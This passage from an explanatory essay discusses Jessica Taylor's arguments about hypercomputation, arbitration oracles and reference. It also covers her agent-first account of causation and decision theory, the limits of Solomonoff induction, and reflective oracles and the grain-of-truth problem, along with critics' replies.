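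She then extends it to arithmetic. Even with a countable model in mind, someone working in PA can string together phrases like "for every *x* there is a *y* such that for every *z*", and seem to be talking about facts that a halting oracle can't decide, then facts that stronger oracles can't decide, and so on. Taylor translates all such statements into a theory without "for every" or "there is", which has only yes-or-no symbols joined by "and", "or" and "not".

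Taylor numbers the statements of the original theory. For each pair of numbers *i* and *j*, a program assumes statement *i* and searches for a proof or a disproof of statement *j*. The new theory has one symbol for each program. If the program finds a proof, the symbol becomes an axiom, and if it finds a disproof, the symbol's negation does. If the search never ends, the symbol can be either true or false. The axioms therefore hold exactly when the symbols record the answers of an arbitration oracle. Taylor then goes through the original statements in order, as she did to complete PA, and uses the symbols to build a formula for each statement's truth value. A statement is provable in the original theory exactly when its translation is provable in the new one, and the same holds for combinations of statements.

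Taylor concludes that statements which appear to be about ever higher levels of hypercomputation may as well be about one fixed low level, that of an arbitration oracle. A commenter objected that the oracle was irrelevant to the translation because an ordinary program can carry it out, but later admitted to having misread how Taylor set up the new theory. Taylor said in the comments that she wanted to show that a kind of "infinitarian reference" is impossible, adding that people interpret both "impossible" and "reference" differently. Someone who believes that we grasp the ordinary numbers by some means other than proof, perhaps by counting, can accept the theorem but still reject her philosophical conclusion.

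### Unconceived trees and ineffable facts

Taylor's argument resembles one that George Berkeley gave in *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713). Berkeley held that only minds and their ideas exist. His spokesman Philonous offers to concede the whole case if Hylas can conceive of a sensible object existing outside every mind. Hylas says this is easy, because he is now conceiving of a tree that nobody perceives. Philonous replies that conceiving of an unconceived thing is a contradiction.

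The standard answer separates the act of thinking from what the thinker thinks. Hylas's thought happens in his mind, but he can think without contradiction that a tree stands somewhere with nobody thinking of it. He doesn't need a particular tree in mind, just as the speaker in the earlier example doesn't need a particular grain of sand. Taylor's version is harder to answer in one respect, because it concerns a thing that nobody can refer to, whereas Berkeley's tree is only one that nobody does conceive of.

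Thomas Nagel, whose book *The View from Nowhere* (1986) popularized the phrase, argued that reality may include things we could never conceive of. He pointed out that people with the permanent mental age of a nine-year-old could never grasp some of what we understand, and argued that there could be beings who understand things we never could. Edward argues in *Nagel on Conceivability* (2021) that Nagel has not made a convincing case against the opposing view, that we could possibly conceive of anything that exists. Taylor can accept that Nagel's beings are possible, because "what they understand and we never could" is a reference of the kind she allows. Nagel also thinks that we cannot fully reach a view from nowhere. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2019), he holds that we can never detach ourselves completely from our own natures.

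Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, moves the question from objects to facts. He agrees that an object about which nothing can truly be said looks paradoxical, since one could truly say that about it. But he sees no paradox in a fact that we can't state, because we could still say other things about it, including that we can't state it. A honeybee can't represent the fact that Greece has an economic crisis, and we may be in the same position with other facts. He worries less about objects because, if aliens had a name for something beyond our reach, they could tell us the name and we could use it, as we use the name "Socrates" that others handed down to us. If he is right, a realist can accept Taylor's conclusion about entities and look for the limits of language among facts.

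Yet Hofweber doubts that there are such facts. In *Conceptual Idealism Without Ontological Idealism* he argues that "every fact" sums up the instances we can put into words, such as that grass is green or that snow is white, rather than ranging over a stock of objects called facts. "We can state every fact" then amounts to a long conjunction of claims like "we can state that grass is green", all of them true. He admits that this might seem "like a cheap trick". The argument also invites the complaint that Taylor's readers made, that it concerns language and not the world. One could ask instead whether we can express what every sentence in every possible language expresses. Hofweber answers that whatever such a sentence expresses is a proposition, and his account of "every" already covers propositions.

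His argument has the advantage over Taylor's of resting on a claim about how English works, which linguists can test. But it offers her little help, because he thinks that talk of things, unlike talk of facts, ranges over whatever exists. In a later book, *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality* (2023), he holds that our minds "constrain, but do not construct" the totality of facts, and that the totality of things is completely independent of us.

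### Claims that defeat themselves

A claim that defeats itself when asserted need not be false. "Nobody is speaking" is false whenever someone says it aloud, but it can be true of an empty room. Hofweber gives an example closer to Taylor's. If nobody ever represents anything about some object, that is a fact about the object, but anyone who stated it of that object would make it false.

Taylor's "cannot" makes her claim stronger than these. Suppose a stone lies in a region from which no signal can reach any speaker, so nobody could single it out. The words "things in regions like that" still cover it. If covering a thing with a general word is enough for reference, the stone is referenceable and Taylor is right that nothing is un-referenceable, but only because the word "thing" applies to everything. If reference requires more, the stone may well be un-referenceable, and someone can say there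 are such stones without contradiction. Taylor would need a further premise to get from "nobody could coherently point to an example" to "there are none", for instance that what nobody could specify can't be the case. That premise is close to verificationism, and a realist will reject it.

Taylor opens the post with Wittgenstein's advice to be silent about what one cannot speak of. Someone who follows it will neither assert nor deny that un-referenceable things exist. One commenter suggested a position of this kind, in which what our language ranges over is vague and we should say only that nothing lies *definitely* outside it. The commenter could think of no argument that the set of un-referenceable things is paradoxical "rather than empty". Taylor wasn't sure whether the category was necessarily empty, like the numbers that are both odd and even, or something vaguer.

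## What the arguments imply for idealized agents and priors

Taylor claims that every reference starts from some standpoint. Her critical agentialism builds on this by taking the standpoint of an agent that receives observations, thinks and acts, and tries to define everything else from there. "Critical" means that the agent's beliefs are conjectures, which logic or observation may refute. Taylor defines consequences through the agent's actions and comes to physics last. Decision theorists usually work in the reverse order, starting from physics, using it to define what would happen if an agent acted differently, and then defining an agent as something that chooses actions for their consequences.

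To refute a false claim such as "if someone strikes this match, it will light", an agent must be able to reach the match, strike it and watch what happens. Taylor defines causal claims through tests of this kind, and notes the similarity to Judea Pearl's theory, in which causal claims are about interventions from outside a system. She treats physical laws the same way. An agent who can drop an object from any height in front of a camera can refute a false formula for how it falls, but only for that set-up and to the camera's precision. Causal claims about things no agent could ever change, such as the mass of a distant star, therefore have no direct test.

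### Running on a computer

An agent told "you will take action A" can refute this by doing something else. It can also refute "I will take action f()", where f is a program that outputs an action, by running f and then doing something different, much as the program N contradicted any program proposed as an arbitration oracle. Taylor concludes that no such statement can hold as a law, so no known, computable function necessarily determines what one does. A commenter called this a straw man, because determinism only requires that the function exist, not that anyone know it.

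The harder case is an agent that believes it is itself a physical computer. Let C be a computer with a sensor, an actuator and a complete log of its past. Taylor gives two ways in which "I effectively run on C" could be refuted:

- There is a policy I could adopt under which, at some time, I would observe one thing and C would observe another.
- There is a policy I could adopt under which, at some time, I would take one action and C would take another.

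She writes "effectively" because running on a computer may involve more than meeting these conditions. An agent can effectively run on several identical computers at once.

The agent cannot refute this claim at will by simulating C and then acting differently. To find out what C does at step 1,000, the agent has to simulate 1,000 steps, and by then step 1,000 is over. Suppose a much faster computer simulates C and shows the agent the result in advance. What the agent sees is part of C's input, so the fast computer has to choose what to show before it can work out what C will do. If the agent always does the opposite of what it is shown, no prediction shown to it can be right. The fast computer can still predict the agent correctly if it does not show the agent its prediction. Taylor concludes that if free will and determinism are compatible, it is because of limits on what the agent can know.

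Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, which Taylor admires, describes choice from outside the agent. Drescher calls a deterministic system a "choice machine" if its actions make sense as means to its goals, even though everything it will do is "inalterably determined once the system starts up". Taylor rejects that last phrase because the future is not yet determined from the agent's own standpoint. She doesn't expect to disagree with Drescher about experimental results.

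A commenter objected that the outside view overrides the agent's, just as someone who feels like a million dollars may have nothing in the bank. Taylor compared the two views to reference frames in relativity. The commenter answered that relativity makes only some quantities depend on the observer, and that determinism is a claim about the universe as a whole. The commenter's argument is stronger, because an agent's inability to know its action beforehand doesn't show that the action is undetermined.

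### Why physics needs observers

Taylor has another reason for putting the agent first, which she calls self-ratification. A set of beliefs fails to ratify itself if it implies that whatever produced it is untrustworthy. For example, a man who thinks he is optimistic only because of a random gene has no reason to trust his optimism. Taylor applies this to Phyllis, an imaginary physics student who believes that physics explains everything and that minds don't exist. If asked why she believes in physics, Phyllis will cite experiments that people observed and theories that people worked out, but she has no such evidence if there are no observers.

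One reader replied that an opponent of dualism thinks beliefs are arrangements of matter, and so passes the test by their own standards. Taylor answered that Phyllis would still need to explain the evidence for physics without mentioning a mind observing anything. But she allows that Phyllis could accept minds and hold that physics determines them. Many physicalists believe this, so the argument works mainly against people who deny observers exist.

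Another reader argued for physicalism using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. In the reader's example, intelligent creatures have evolved in such a grid and we are watching from outside. They talk, refer to things and make decisions, and we can explain all of it mechanically. Some of them theorize that reference or free will is fundamental, and we can see that they are confused. The reader asked why we should think we are any different.

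Taylor replied that we have direct access to the state of the grid, a pattern of ons and offs. To find creatures or references in it, we have to match the pattern to ideas like "reference" that we already know from use. The creatures could say the same about us. Each side could then build a neutral map of both worlds, and Taylor agrees that such a map shouldn't treat anyone as special. That concedes most of what the reader wanted. Her reply shows that we start from our own standpoint when we look for minds in physics, but not that the world contains anything beyond the physics.

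### Five dollars or ten

Taylor also uses this account to develop what she calls subjective implication decision theory. The agent works out what reward its beliefs imply for each available action and chooses the action with the highest reward. Suppose the agent may take either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill. It believes that taking the 5 would bring a reward of 5 and taking the 10 a reward of 10, so it takes the 10.

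This becomes less trivial once the agent thinks of itself as a physical thing, and Taylor supplies the missing steps. If I choose the 10, so does C, because I effectively run on C. If C chooses the 10, C will soon hold it. So if I choose the 10, I will get it.

A known problem with reasoning by implication is that, in logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. An agent that had proved it would take the 5 could therefore also prove "if I take the 10, I will get nothing", and take the 5 for that reason. Taylor acknowledged this problem in a later note and described a known remedy, in which the agent takes any action it has proved it won't take. If its reasoning is sound, it will then never find such a proof.

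Taylor first wrote that her theory differs from evidential decision theory, in which an agent takes the action that would be the best news about the outcome. A commenter pointed out that the two theories give the same answer to every problem in her post. She replied that they did seem "quite similar" and changed the text. When someone later asked what to read for her current thinking on decision theory, she still listed her account of agency, but called it "somewhat underspecified or problematic in places". She thought it had led to more specific work, including a treatment of counterfactuals in linear logic, where a proof uses up its premises.

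### What Solomonoff induction leaves out

An agent that treats its beliefs as conjectures must also decide how much weight to give each one before seeing any evidence. Solomonoff induction is an idealized way to do this. To predict a sequence of bits, it considers every program that might be producing them and halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length. It then drops the programs that the data contradict and predicts according to the weight of those that remain. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the hypotheses as all computable probability measures, which by the Church–Turing thesis should include essentially any conceivable natural environment.

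The hypotheses don't include a true halting oracle. Suppose a box goes through a list of all programs and prints 1 for each that halts and 0 for each that doesn't. No program prints this sequence, so none of the hypotheses is right about all of it.

Despite this omission, the inductor can predict the box's answers well without ever having a correct theory of the box. A program can reproduce the first million answers if it is given the number of the first million programs that halt, which takes about 20 bits to write down. It runs them all in parallel until that many have halted, and the rest must run forever. So some short program always fits the answers so far, and the inductor's total loss grows only logarithmically with the number of answers.

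The general theorem that Kosoy mentioned in her objection to Taylor's first post helps explain why a computable agent can't do much better. A computable procedure can asymptotically test a complete hypothesis about the environment only if the hypothesis describes a computable environment. A hypothesis is complete if it leaves nothing about the agent's observations open. Testing it asymptotically means that the agent's confidence in it tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, though the agent need never reach a final verdict.

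If a hypothesis that fixes every bit is true, confidence in it stays above one half from some point on, say the thousandth observation. A stricter test rejects the hypothesis if confidence falls below one half at any later point. This test never rejects the predicted sequence, and it eventually rejects every other sequence, because confidence tends to 0 on those sequences. The hypothesis is therefore refutable, and by Kelly and Schulte's argument about binary observations, a program can compute everything it predicts. So even an agent willing to wait forever can't test whether a box is a true halting oracle.

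The claim "This box is an arbitration oracle" is incomplete because it does not specify the box's answers about non-halting programs. For this reason, neither this theorem nor Kelly and Schulte's argument applies to it.

### Should a prior include hypercomputers?

One could still give weight to hypotheses that no test can confirm. Taylor replied that simplicity would favour a real hypercomputer over an imitation by only a constant factor. She was referring to "hyper-Solomonoff induction", whose prior includes hypercomputers. If the imitation takes 100 more bits to describe, for example, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰.

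A factor that large would settle the matter for most people, whether or not it is constant. But the factor depends on the language used to write the descriptions, and in some languages the imitation would have the shorter description. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes a common Bayesian view that a prior expresses assumptions nobody can justify absolutely, so no prior is truly universal. On that view, whether to include hypercomputers is one more assumption.

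In another discussion, a commenter who relied on the same theorem as Kosoy argued that there is no need to include them, because hypercomputation is "just a mathematical abstraction". Someone asked what an AI should believe if every street corner had a shop selling boxes that solved the halting problem and never seemed to fail. The commenter would want the AI to use the boxes, but thought computable hypotheses about how the boxes' output relates to what the AI observes would be enough for that.

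A critic raised Chow's worry that the same argument would count against ordinary computers. The commenter saw a difference in principle, because for any computable function, some series of tests would make one ever more certain that a machine computes it, if it does, while no series of tests does this for an uncomputable function. But the commenter accepted that one could slowly become confident that a box computes *some* function in a class of uncomputable ones, such as the functions that the axioms of set theory can't rule out as the halting function. The class itself has a computable description, which is the test for membership.

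This is close to Taylor's position on arbitration oracles. Both sides accept that an agent can investigate an incomplete hypothesis that only a hypercomputer could satisfy. They disagree about whether to call it a hypothesis about hypercomputation.

### Reflective oracles

Taylor took the idea of an arbitration oracle from her earlier work on a different problem with Solomonoff induction. Writing as jessicata in *Forum Digest* (2015), she explained that if the environment contains the inductor, the environment is uncomputable and the usual guarantee of accuracy no longer applies. The slides by Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) for *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* trace this to the need for a halting oracle. The inductor needs one to avoid getting stuck on hypotheses that loop, but a halting oracle can only deal with programs that don't consult an oracle themselves.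 Kusum shows in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) that a stronger oracle only moves the problem up a level. For any deterministic oracle, the best predictor of the environments that use it is too powerful to be one of them.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. The oracle takes a probability *p* and a program M, which may flip coins and consult the same oracle. If M outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*, the oracle must answer 1. If the probability is less than *p*, it must answer 0. If the two are equal, it may answer either way, with any odds.

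The random answers remove the usual contradiction. Suppose M asks the oracle whether M will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then outputs the opposite of the answer. If M were more likely to output 1, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, and M would always output 0. If M were more likely to output 0, the oracle would always answer 0, and M would always output 1. So the oracle must answer 1 half the time, and M must output 1 half the time. M is the agent from earlier that defies every prediction it sees. A prediction of "50 per cent" can be right about M, though no definite prediction can.

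Suppose M is an ordinary program that uses neither coins nor the oracle, and set *p* to one half. If M outputs 0 or 1, the oracle must give the same answer. Later versions of the definition allow either answer if M never halts. These are the rules for an arbitration oracle. A reader of Taylor's second hypercomputation post noticed that arbitration seems to be both the strongest thing anyone can falsify and the strongest that can consistently apply to itself if random answers are allowed. The reader wondered whether this was a coincidence.

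Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano use their oracle to build agents. Suppose action 0 earns 20 dollars and action 1 earns 15, which the agent values at 1 and 0.75. The agent can't always find the better action by simulating the world, because the world may contain other agents that are simulating the agent itself. Instead it describes a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2, or 0.375, and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half. The oracle answers 0, and the agent takes action 0. If several such agents play a game, they reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. The oracle supplies the random choices that some equilibria require.

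The paper treats its players as ordinary parts of the environment, no more special than "rocks or clouds". Five years later, Taylor took the opposite approach in critical agentialism, treating the agent as basic and physics as derivative.

### A grain of truth

A player who uses Bayesian updating can learn to predict opponents if the player's prior gives some probability to what they actually do, a condition called the "grain of truth". It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each strategy cooperates until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also one of them. Adding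 tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, can put the best response outside the enlarged class.

Their solution is the class of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out. It includes every computable strategy and the relevant best responses. But a Bayesian player who doesn't know the rules of the game may never learn to play well, because it avoids risky moves it could learn from. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Players who do this come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium.

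A paper Taylor co-wrote in 2016 also shows that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce ever better approximations to it without knowing how good they are. So no single method can turn every reflective oracle into a halting oracle. If one could, a program could use the resulting halting oracle to compute what the limit-computable oracle answers about that program, then do the opposite with certainty, making the answer wrong. Since every reflective oracle can serve as an arbitration oracle, no single method can turn every arbitration oracle into a halting oracle either. The 2016 paper therefore already implied the result about consistent guessing that Taylor published in 2024.

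In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, give a solution to the original problem about Bayesian players in a known, repeated game. They say that the 2016 paper, which concentrated on unknown games, did not fully state or prove one. They also explain how their solution avoids earlier impossibility theorems, which assumed that for any randomizing strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only makes moves the randomizing one might make. This assumption fails for a player who uses a reflective oracle to ask at round *t* what the *t*-th program would do and then does the opposite, because no deterministic strategy in the class can always match that player's moves.

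The solution requires all the players to use the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see how to justify this for people. If two drivers must choose a side of the road, both can choose the left under one reflective oracle and the right under another, so drivers with different oracles might collide. Assuming a single oracle is more natural when one agent is predicting its own behaviour. Wyeth and colleagues apply their result to Self-AIXI, an idealized agent that predicts its future actions instead of planning them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that Self-AIXI still doesn't regard itself as part of its environment, and uses reflective oracles and a variant of them for agents that do.

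Kusum connects this work to incomplete hypotheses. Suppose every even bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, and the odd bits follow no computable rule. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn the even-bit rule, because someone can use its predictions to choose odd bits that keep misleading it. A normalized version does learn the rule, and so does the reflective inductor. Kusum's proof compares the inductor with a hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the inductor's forecasts on odd ones. With a reflective oracle, the inductor includes this hypothesis among its own, so the hypothesis can outperform the inductor only by an amount that depends on the length of its description.

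The theorem also covers rules that only limit the probability of the next bit to some range, provided that a program can compute the range. "This box is an arbitration oracle" doesn't meet that condition, because the program would have to determine whether the box could give either answer, and so whether the program the box is asked about halts.
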